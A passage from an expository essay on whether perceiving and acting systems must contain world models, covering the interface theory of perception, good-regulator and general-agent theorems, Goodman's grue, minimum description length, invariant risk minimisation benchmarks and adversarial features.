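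### What remains of Hoffman's case

If the frog's only task is laying eggs and it has two percepts, the interface has no error and the order-preserving encoding has an error of 0.25. With four percepts, both encodings can have no error, so the interface's advantage depends on percepts being scarce or requiring many resources. Berke and colleagues accept that the interface theory may suit animals with very few goals, and suggest that a dung beetle may have only one goal for its ball of dung.

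Animals with many tasks also have to merge some states if they have too few percepts for all the states their tasks separate, and payoffs determine which ones. If a frog has two percepts and egg-laying matters three times as much as feeding, its average error is 0.0625 with the egg-laying interface and 0.1875 with the order-preserving encoding. Selection then favours the interface even though the frog has two tasks.

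Hoffman's colleagues Singh and Prakash respond to the argument from many tasks in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*. They say that evolution probably produces several representations, each tuned to a group of similar payoff functions. If the frog could switch between an egg-laying encoding and a feeding encoding, it would need only two percepts at a time and would make no errors. But if it had both encodings at once, the two percepts together would identify the salt level, because level 1 is bad for eggs and good for feeding, level 2 is good for both, level 3 is good only for eggs, and level 4 is bad for both. Several narrow representations therefore hide the state of the world only if the animal cannot combine them.

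Hoffman is also right that selection does not favour distinguishing states that have the same payoffs on every task. Dalla Riva's theorem predicts a distinction only where the tasks already reward one, but Dalla Riva argues that this is not circular because the rewards are facts about an animal's surroundings that biologists can investigate. Biologists would still need a fairly complete list of the animal's tasks before they could use the theorem to predict much about its perception.

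The theorem doesn't refute Hoffman's claim that space and time belong only to the interface, because percepts can reflect every difference between states without resembling those states. But the evolutionary argument gives little support for that claim either, because its examples are frogs, pools and eggs, which are objects in space and time. Hoffman could say that selection works the same way in any world where things copy themselves with variation, but he would then need other evidence about what has payoffs in that world.

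### Networks trained on one objective or many

The result about zero error applies to any fixed encoding, however it arose. Suppose one layer of a neural network feeds separate outputs for several tasks, and those outputs receive no other information about the input. If the network makes no errors, the layer must have different activations for any two inputs that need different answers on some task, because identical activations cannot produce different answers from the same output. A layer that copied the input would also meet this condition. Most large networks have enough capacity to keep unnecessary distinctions, so even many tasks would not force them to form a compact representation of the state.

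The comparison between training and evolution is only an analogy. Dalla Riva's proof that populations reach good encodings relies on reproduction and mutation, and he says gradient descent would need an entirely different proof. Networks also rarely reach zero error, and small errors can hide important mergers.

In the ruler and melanoma case, suppose 10 per cent of the training photographs show a malignant mole with a ruler and only 0.1 per cent show a benign mole with one. If the correct output is 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, the task distance between these two states is 1. Merging them adds only (0.1 × 0.001)/0.101, or about 0.001, to the mean squared error, so separating them would barely improve performance in training. More tasks would not necessarily help, because they can increase the task distance between two states but do not make benign moles with rulers more common in the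 photographs.

A language model has one objective, predicting the next word, but we could treat each question that might follow a story as a separate task. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations for the story cannot depend on a later question, so they resemble the frog's fixed encoding. The resemblance is limited because the model can still use the words of the story when it reaches the question, so it may not have computed the state of affairs beforehand. Two states of the world that always lead people to write the same words have a task distance of zero, however different they are.

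## Proofs that a competent agent must contain a model

Dalla Riva's theorem guarantees only that an encoding without errors keeps certain states distinct. In other theorems, the premise is that an agent can do something, such as hold a temperature steady or carry out a long series of instructions, and the conclusion is that it must contain a model of its environment. These theorems differ greatly in how much competence they assume and how they define a model.

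### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps something else steady despite disturbances. Engineers had often modeled a system before designing a regulator for it, but regarded this as optional. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that it was necessary. They also concluded that the brain can regulate well only by forming models of its environment as it learns.

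In their account, the state of the system and the regulator's response together fix an outcome, and the best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or warm equally often, and a thermostat can set a heater to high, low or off. The matching setting (high for cold, low for mild, off for warm) always gives a room temperature of 20 °C. If the thermostat chooses "high" half the time in mild weather and otherwise chooses the matching setting, the room is at 25 °C one time in six, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If it always chooses the matching setting, the entropy is zero.

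The theorem states that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so its response is a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*). The proof has two cases. If a regulator sometimes gives different responses to one state and these lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting towards whichever is already more common, so it isn't one of the best. If the different responses lead to the same outcome, a regulator that always gave one of them would do equally well and be simpler.

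Here, "model" means only the function *h*, which can be trivial. In a cellar that stays at 12 °C in all weather with the heater off, the simplest optimal thermostat never turns the heater on. Its response is a constant function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy also doesn't require a good result, since a thermostat that held a bedroom at exactly 45 °C would score perfectly. Conant and Ashby noted that some of the best regulators are needlessly complex and therefore not models, but their title omits this exception.

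### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state. One can relax this assumption, but the theorem then shows only that the regulator behaves as if it first works out the state and then acts on it, whether or not it does so internally.

Wentworth's repair requires the regulator to store information before it receives the task the information is for. Suppose a forecaster reads some instruments in the morning, keeps a short note and throws the readings away. In the evening someone offers a bet on whether it will rain. If the bet is always at even odds, the same note will do for a 60 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of rain, because the forecaster should bet on rain either way. If the odds can vary, the note has to distinguish the two. At odds that would be fair for a 75 per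 cent chance, the forecaster should bet on rain if the chance is 90 per cent and against it if the chance is 60 per cent.

The repaired theorem applies when the regulator makes the best possible decisions, receives information in stages, and stores as little as it can, and when later information can pose enough different problems. There are enough problems if, for any two different probability distributions over the system's states, at least one problem has a different best answer under each. Under these conditions, whatever the regulator stores must correspond one-to-one to the probabilities of the system's states given the early information. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* builds on Wentworth's work and also allows chance to affect the outcome.

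This is a much better candidate for a model than a constant function. But the condition on storage is essential, because a forecaster with plenty of paper could copy down all the readings, and so could a large neural network with spare capacity.

### From control theory to doorstops

Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham stated in 1976. Roughly, if a controller completely cancels a lasting disturbance, and still does so when the controlled system changes slightly, it must contain a mechanism that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance. For example, when a car on cruise control reaches a long, even hill, the hill pulls it back with a constant force *d*. If the controller's extra push is *K* times the shortfall in speed, *e*, the car settles where *Ke* = *d* and stays too slow by *d*/*K*. If the push instead depends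 on the running total of the shortfall, it grows until the shortfall is zero, at which point it matches the pull of the hill. A running total can hold a constant value, so it models a constant disturbance. To cancel the tide in a harbour, a controller would need oscillators with the tide's frequencies, much like Kelvin's tide predictor. The principle requires a model of the disturbance, but the cruise control need not contain anything that corresponds to the car.

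*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) avoids the strong assumptions that such results often need, but the model in its theorem depends partly on how an observer interprets the agent. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent regulates successfully if there is a set of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. Whenever the agent is in state *x*, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with *x* in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information, so every successful regulator has a model in this sense.

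A doorstop has a model too. It has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable. The beliefs attributed to a detective would change with every clue. The aquatic organism that swims down when it is too hot falls somewhere in between, because its sensations change the beliefs an observer would attribute to it about the water. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial and do not yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is.

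### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind assume an agent that succeeds in many situations, unlike a doorstop, which does one job in one kind of situation. Their proofs recover facts about the environment from the agent's choices, and others can check those facts.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and on a set of variables linked by cause and effect. A shift is an intervention on those variables, such as fixing one at a chosen value. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to make good decisions there without first experimenting on the patients.

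They prove that if an agent decides optimally after every such shift, including random mixtures of shifts, its decisions determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. The result covers every variable that influences the payoff, even those the agent never observes. It holds for almost all environments, except where the probabilities happen to be finely tuned.

The photographs of skin lesions can illustrate the method of proof. Suppose 20 per cent of moles are malignant, and a correct diagnosis earns one point. Before the agent sees a photograph, an experimenter tells it that a technician will either add a ruler to the photograph, with probability *q*, or substitute a malignant mole. The probability of malignancy is then 0.2*q* + (1 − *q*). An optimal agent answers "malignant" if this is above one half, so it switches to "benign" when *q* rises past 0.625. Someone who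 knew only the switching point could calculate that the malignancy rate after adding rulers is 1 − 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.2.

The experimenter then repeats the test with a technician who removes rulers. If the switching point is again 0.625, the agent is correctly treating rulers as having no effect on cancer. An agent that mistook the correlation for a causal effect would switch at different points in the two tests.

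If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities contain errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to decide well after any of these shifts.

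The theorem therefore limits what training can achieve. The correlation between rulers and melanomas does not show which causes which, so no training method can guarantee a robust diagnosis from it without other data or a suitable inductive bias.

The proof applies only to very competent agents, since they must cope with interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal only part of the causal structure. Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its reward, which is true of making a diagnosis from a photograph but not of driving a car. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to some sequences of decisions that do change those variables.

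### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has finitely many states and transition probabilities that never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal may consist of several steps in a required order, and its depth is the number of steps. An agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of at most that depth, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible, where δ is the allowed shortfall.

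Richens and his co-authors show how to recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability *p* that a robot's push moves a block into the goal region. The procedure has four steps:

1. Offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can raise its arm and then make *N* pushes of which at most *k* work, or lower its arm and then make *N* pushes of which more than *k* work. It puts the block back after each push.
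2. Record only the first movement, which commits the robot to one of the two.
3. Repeat the offer for each *k* from 0 to *N*, and find the value *k*\* at which the robot switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*".
4. Estimate *p* as *k*\*/*N*.

"More than *k*" is usually the better choice when *k* is small, and "at most *k*" is usually better when *k* is large. The two are about equally likely to succeed when *k* is near *Np*, the average number of successes, so a competent robot has to switch near there. It must also choose before making any pushes, so Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model does not help.

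Each push adds two steps to the goal, and the initial movement adds one, so *N* pushes make a goal of depth *n* = 2*N* + 1. The error in the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *p* = 0.5, a depth of 101 and an allowed shortfall of 10 per cent, this is √(0.5/90), so the observer would know *p* to within about 0.075 after offering choices about only 50 pushes.

In this case the bound is loose. With 50 pushes, the probability of at most 24 successes is 44.4 per cent, and that of more than 24 is 55.6 per cent. A robot that chose "at most 24" would succeed no more than 80 per cent as often as the best possible robot, which is below the required 90 per cent. For the same reason, it cannot choose "more than 25". It must switch at exactly 25, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5.

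Greater depth can make up for poor performance. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate but does so for goals up to depth 1,001, the maximum error for *p* = 0.5 is only about 0.071. However, a competent agent can contain almost no information about a rare event. If *p* is 0.001, an agent with a depth of 101 and a 10 per cent shortfall may give an estimate that is off by 0.0047, nearly five times the true value.

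The recovered model predicts the results of actions but need not capture the mechanism that produces them. If two variables change at the same moment, the transition probabilities generally do not show whether one causes the other. The authors conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

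The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. A robot that chooses at random may sometimes raise its arm and sometimes lower it for the same *k*, so the observer looks for the value of *k* at which raising becomes more likely than lowering.

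This works only if the allowed shortfall is below one half. A robot that chose its goal by coin toss and then pursued it perfectly would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would contain no information about *p*. The guarantee is also weaker. For *p* = 0.5, 50 pushes and a 10 per cent shortfall, the maximum error rises from about 0.075 to 0.12.

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent cannot observe the full state, even if all states look identical to it. The goals have no time limit, and an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the starting state as often as the goal requires, so it only needs to make the right first choice. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without ever observing that it has done so, and that a penalty for delay might make the result false. The result also requires goals to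 refer to the true state. If they refer only to what the agent observes, and all states look identical, an agent can be optimal without encoding any transition probabilities.

A further result, by Cifuentes, uses a choice between just two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. These goals are much simpler than the choice between "at most 25 of 50" and "more than 25 of 50", which, written out in full, lists every possible sequence of successes and failures, about a quadrillion in all. If an optimal robot prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row, then *p* must lie between (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup> and (1 − *p*)<sup>7</sup>, which puts it between about 0.188 and 0.203. For agents that do not randomise, this method's error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the general bound in the 2025 theorem.

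### Whether the agent uses the model

An observer may recover a model from an agent's behaviour even though the agent never consults one. Suppose the robot has only a table with 51 entries, one for each *k* from 0 to 50, and each entry is either "raise arm" or "lower arm". The observer can find *p* by checking where the entries change, but the robot never uses a probability, just as the tic-tac-toe table never uses a board.

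Richens and his co-authors accept the limitation. They write that they have proved that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a model, but have not shown that the agent plans with the model or what it knows in any deeper sense. Their claim is about information. Whatever process filled in the table correctly had to get the information about *p* from somewhere, so producing a general agent is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to train general agents without that information, but it does not show that the agent shares Craik's "relation-structure" with its environment.

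A lookup table could cover the small set of goals that the proof uses. No physical table could list every possible goal, because the number of goals grows too fast with depth, so an agent that handled them all would need something more compact. The argument for a compact model therefore relies on the agent's wider competence and limited memory, as Wentworth's theorem does, and the extraction procedure tests neither.

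The paper also argues that a network's activations must encode the model, because the activations determine what the network does. But on any one occasion, the activations need only determine whether the arm goes up or down. The estimate of *p* comes from comparing many occasions, so finding a model in the activations is a separate task. In all these theorems, the experimenter also tells the agent its task or the shift that has occurred. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents that are told neither and see only their own history, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in their memory.

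*General agents contain world models* argues that its procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities, within a stated error. This responds to a possible objection that one can fit beliefs to almost any behaviour. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, for example, assigns probabilities and preferences to any agent whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency, whether or not the probabilities are accurate. The paper's result also differs from the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, in which different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system. The recovered probabilities are accurate only if the agent really succeeds, as the paper assumes. If the agent is competent only by the standards of its own mistaken model, the procedure recovers that model.

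### Agents that escape the theorems

Real agents often do well on most goals and fail completely on a few. A single complete failure makes δ equal to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The paper tests this case with agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents came to handle deeper goals with a low average shortfall. This suggests that the strict condition is stronger than necessary, although the test environment was very small.

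*World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers an agent that fails badly at a goal but whose choices would be competent if some inaccurate model of the environment were true. The paper's inequalities imply that the model's errors must be large enough to account for the failure.

The requirement to contain a model does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. The 2025 paper proves that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. For example, a robot could always choose correctly between pushing and pulling without knowing whether a push works 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

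The proof also need not apply to an agent with few goals, such as the aquatic organism, whose single goal is to stay at the right temperature. The goals in the proof are unusual, because choosing between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" amounts to betting on a probability, and it is not very surprising that an agent that always bets well must have information about the odds. The authors reply that many other sets of simple tasks would probably serve as well. They also suggest that animals may have faced such tasks in nature, since an animal that might die on its first attempt cannot learn from repeated trials. Whether ordinary goals would reveal as much is still an open question, and in many environments the agent could not make 50 attempts anyway, because some actions, such as breaking a vase, cannot be undone.

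The network that Winkler and colleagues tested makes one decision about each photograph, so the theorem about long goals does not apply to it. The theorem about shifts would apply if the network kept diagnosing well under all the relevant interventions, but adding a scale bar made it fail. Neither theorem therefore gives any reason to think the network has a model, although the failure does not prove that it lacks one.

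## Choosing between regularities that fit the data equally well

Few learned systems succeed widely enough for such theorems to apply to them. More often, people have a finite record of past cases and several rules that fit it equally well, so the fit cannot show which rule reflects how the world works. Philosophers and machine learning researchers have instead proposed choosing rules that are short, that explain, or that keep working when conditions change.

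### Green emeralds and grue ones

Goodman invented the word "grue" for his riddle of induction. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a chosen date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The first new emerald examined in 2030 will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. No stone has to change colour, since the grue rule implies that emeralds not examined before 2030 were blue all along.

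Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green object as one that is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* adds that mentioning a time does not disqualify a concept. For example, cosmologists can reasonably generalise about whatever happened within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

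Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. This describes what people do but does not justify it, because every past success of "green" was equally a success of "grue". Lorenz's inherited hypotheses may include an expectation that things of the same kind keep their colour, but selection could not have distinguished ancestors who expected green from those who expected grue, because they all lived before 2030.

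### Averaging over every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorem is a mathematical result related to Goodman's riddle. Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe a photograph of a mole, which gives eight kinds of photograph, and the moles in each kind are either all benign or all malignant. A learner sees the correct label for five kinds. The other three can be labelled in eight ways, and each of the three is malignant in four of those ways and benign in four. Averaged over the eight ways, every learning method is right about the unseen kinds half the time.

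*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result that if all labellings are equally likely, the expected error rate on unseen inputs is (|*Y*| − 1)/|*Y*|, where |*Y*| is the number of possible labels. This is the same error rate as random guessing, one half for two labels and nine tenths for ten.

The weak point of the no free lunch theorem is its assumption that all labellings are equally likely, because nearly all of them have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems the world contains and how well a learner's inductive bias suits them. A learner that prefers simple labellings will do well if the true ones are simple. They do seem to be simple in our world, but the evidence for this is past experience, and a follower of Goodman will ask why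 it should continue.

### The shortest description

To prefer simple rules, one needs a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs them. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned a similar idea into a practical method in 1978, the principle of minimum description length. It selects the hypothesis *H* that minimises

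*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to state the data *D* for someone who already knows the hypothesis.

Listing a sequence of 1,000 bits in a table takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a 50-bit rule gets all but ten of them right. Identifying each exception takes about 10 bits, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10, so the rule and its exceptions together take about 50 + 10 × 10 = 150 bits. A 100-bit rule with two exceptions would be better, at about 120 bits. A 200-bit rule with no exceptions would be worse than either, because its extra length adds more bits than removing the exceptions saves. Choosing the shortest total description therefore allows some errors instead of treating every accident in the data as part of the pattern.

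Such a saving is very unlikely to be luck. There are fewer than 2<sup>151</sup> descriptions of at most 150 bits, but 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sequences, so the chance that a random sequence compresses this far is below 2<sup>−849</sup>. This also explains why the tic-tac-toe table is a poor model, since the grid program plays equally well and has a far shorter description.

An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an event it assigns probability *p*. Language models are trained to minimize the same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm, so training lowers *L*(*D*|*H*). Training does not explicitly penalize *L*(*H*), although common techniques that keep a network's adjustable numbers small have a loosely similar effect.

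Goodman's problem returns here because which rule is shorter depends on the language. In ordinary terms, "always green" is shorter than "green for the first 1,000 stones, then blue", because stating when the colour switches takes about 10 more bits. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the second rule becomes "always grue", and "always green" is longer because it has to include the switch. Both rules fit every stone so far, so the data cannot be used to choose between them.

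Defenders of compression have a partial answer. For any two general-purpose programming languages *A* and *B*,

*K*<sub>*A*</sub>(*x*) ≤ *K*<sub>*B*</sub>(*x*) + *c*,

where *K*(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data *x* in each language and *c* is the length of a program that translates *B* into *A*. The constant does not depend on the data. If two hypotheses differ by a million bits, a translator of a few thousand bits cannot reverse their order. But "green" and "grue" differ by about 10 bits, and any translator may be longer than that. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, either, so researchers have to pick some practical code, and in doing so they choose a language again.

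A more ordinary difficulty in telling world models from pattern-fitting is that a spurious regularity is often simpler than the truth. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of a network trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the network learns to classify the landscape and then fails on cows at the beach.

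Suppose a 50-bit rule about the background is right about 980 of 1,000 photographs, and a 400-bit rule about the animals' shapes is right about all of them. Listing the background rule's 20 exceptions takes about 10 bits each, so its total length is 50 + 20 × 10 = 250 bits, which is shorter than the shape rule. With 10,000 photographs and the same error rate, it has 200 exceptions at about 13 bits each, and its total length is about 2,700 bits, so the shape rule is shorter. More data therefore help only if the background sometimes misleads. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, the background rule remains shorter however many photographs there are.

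### Explanations that are hard to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that we should judge explanations by how hard they are to vary, rather than by their predictions. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would stop it from accounting for the facts. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld. The myth would account for winter just as well with another goddess, bargain or emotion. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year, and few of its details could change without it failing to account for the seasons.

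*Gears in Understanding* (2017), an essay by Valentine on the forum LessWrong, proposes three tests for a related quality. A model is "gears-level" if its parts constrain one another as the gears in a clock do. The table applies Deutsch's requirement and Valentine's tests to the tilt of the Earth and to a rule of thumb that a Londoner might learn from experience.

| Test | The Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.5° | June is warm and December is cold |
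|---|---|---|
| Can someone vary the details and still account for the facts? (Deutsch) | Hardly. With no tilt there would be almost no seasons | Yes. The rule gives no reason why the warm month is June and not March |
| If the model proved false, what else would follow? (Valentine) | The Arctic's midnight sun and Australia's December summer would need another explanation | Almost nothing about anywhere else |
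| Is it incoherent to suppose that the model is right but one part is different? (Valentine) | Yes. The tilt cannot give London and Sydney summer in the same month | No. December could be mild while June stayed warm |
| Could someone who forgot one part work it out from the rest? (Valentine) | Yes. London's noon sun stands 62° high in June and 15° in December, and half the difference is the tilt | No. June's weather does not imply December's |

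Both approaches help somewhat with emeralds. Emeralds are green because they contain small amounts of chromium or vanadium, which absorb much of the red and violet light. If the stones examined after 2030 were blue, either their composition or the behaviour of those metals would have to differ. Chromium also colours rubies, so a change in its behaviour could affect them too. A follower of Goodman could still rewrite all of chemistry to include the date. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch replies that adding an unexplained exception to a theory makes it a worse explanation. This is more convincing than an appeal to the popularity of the word "green", though it assumes that the world has explanations to find.

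A false theory can pass these tests, as Laplace's caloric account of sound did. The tests also have no unit of measurement, so two people may disagree about how hard a theory is to vary. Applying the tests requires identifying a model's parts. This is easy when the parts are a planet and its axis, but nobody knows in advance which groups of a neural network's parameters act as its parts.

### Regularities that survive intervention

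A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. The idea behind this example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it, is roughly that if *C* causes *E*, then one can change *E* by manipulating *C* in the right way. The best-known modern version is James Woodward's interventionism, in which an intervention on *C* changes *C* without affecting *E* by any other route and without being correlated with other causes of *E*.

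*Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) argues that a generalisation explains something only if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions, though not necessarily all. For example, the force of a spring is proportional to how far someone stretches it, but only until the spring deforms. Invariance therefore comes in degrees, and a limited regularity can still be causal.

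*Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives a more troubling example. Samantha cannot read because she lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. If her genes had given her lighter skin, she could have learned to read. By the interventionist test, her genes are a cause of her illiteracy, but the connection would disappear in a fairer society. A system that learned this connection would have learned a causal relationship, but its predictions would be wrong almost everywhere else.

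In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned invariance into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. It takes data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and searches for a set of variables that predicts the outcome in the same way in all of them, with the same error distribution. Other sets may predict better within each hospital, but their relation to the outcome changes between hospitals.

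A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why a better predictor can be the wrong one. A cause *X*₁ affects an outcome *Y*, which affects a symptom *X*₂:

*X*₁ = noise of variance σ²,  
*Y* = *X*₁ + noise of variance σ²,  
*X*₂ = *Y* + noise of variance 1.

The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction from *X*₁ alone is *Y* = *X*₁ in both. The best prediction from both variables is 0.09*X*₁ + 0.91*X*₂ in the first environment and 0.05*X*₁ + 0.95*X*₂ in the second. In the first environment, the mean squared error is 10 using *X*₁ alone and about 0.9 using both variables, so any method that minimises error will rely on the symptom, *X*₂. But if someone treats the symptom and holds *X*₂ at zero, the predictor that uses both variables becomes nearly useless, while the one that uses *X*₁ alone works as before. Invariant causal prediction does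 not suit this case, because the size of the errors in *Y* also differs between the environments.

### Coloured digits

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, and a photograph is only a list of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which has to find the variables too. It looks for a representation of the input such that the same final classifier is the best one in every training environment. In practice, it minimises

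Σ<sub>*e*</sub> [*R*<sub>*e*</sub>(Φ) + λ‖∇<sub>*w*</sub> *R*<sub>*e*</sub>(*w*Φ)‖²], evaluated at *w* = 1,

where Φ is the network's output, *R*<sub>*e*</sub> is its average error in environment *e*, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term measures how quickly the error in one environment would change if every output were scaled slightly up or down. If the network relies on a cue that is stronger in some environments than in others, some of them would benefit from larger outputs and some from smaller ones, so the term cannot be zero everywhere.

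The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. The network had to answer 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but the researchers reversed a random quarter of the labels, so no network could score above 75 per cent from the shapes alone. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and only 10 per cent in the test.

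| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training did worse than guessing in the test because the network relied mostly on colour. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ordinary training's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. This worked only because the link between colour and label varied between the two training environments. If colour had matched the label 85 per cent of the time in both, it would have looked as invariant as shape.

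### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), written by two of the people who devised IRM, compares nine methods on seven collections of images. They trained 45,900 networks, each time keeping one environment out of training and testing on it. When they chose each method's settings using only the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy and IRM 66.0. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point.

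The comparison also included the coloured digits, with each of the three environments serving in turn as the test. IRM scored 51.8 per cent and ordinary training 52.0. When the researchers chose the settings using the test environment, IRM rose to 70.2 per cent and ordinary training to 58.5. IRM could therefore ignore colour, but apparently only if its settings were chosen using the test environment. Colour improves accuracy in the training environments, so choosing settings by that accuracy favours networks that use colour.

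Later work mostly confirmed the finding. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the two cues, making colour stable and shape unstable, and the practical version of IRM failed more clearly. *ERM++* (2023) outperformed recent specialised methods on the 2020 benchmark simply by tuning ordinary training more carefully.

These methods may fail because they cannot identify the causes of an outcome from pixels. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, avoided that problem by using tables with named variables and choosing the likely causes themselves. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They compared predictors across 16 tasks, each with data from several populations. In every task, predictors that used all the variables were more accurate than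 those that used only the causes, both in the populations they were trained on and in new ones.

That result makes sense because high blood pressure is evidence of diabetes in nearly every population, so ignoring it discards useful information. The causal predictor's advantage is that it protects against the worst case, such as a population in which everyone takes blood pressure drugs, but ordinary differences between populations are rarely that severe.

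Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons for the disappointing record. The available environments usually do not determine which variables are invariant, and the invariant ones may predict poorly. They also prove, for linear models, when causal knowledge helps if a few labelled examples from the new population are available. If two candidate predictors differ in error by Δ on that population, the number of examples needed to choose reliably between them is roughly proportional to 1/Δ. Large shifts make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot.

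All of this is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, and invariance can still be good evidence of a world model. But the benchmarks show that penalizing variation does not reliably produce a system with a world model, and that a moderate change of population is a weak test of whether a system has one.

### Features that people cannot see

Besides misleading cues that a person could notice, such as grass or a ruler, networks use cues that people cannot see. Researchers had known for years that a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a network call a dog a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues attributed these "adversarial examples" to networks' use of such invisible cues, whereas many researchers had regarded them as a malfunction.

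They let the label *y* be +1 or −1 and define a feature *f*(*x*) as a number that the network computes from the image *x*. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an opponent makes the most harmful small change to each image. A feature that meets only the first condition predicts the label but is not robust.

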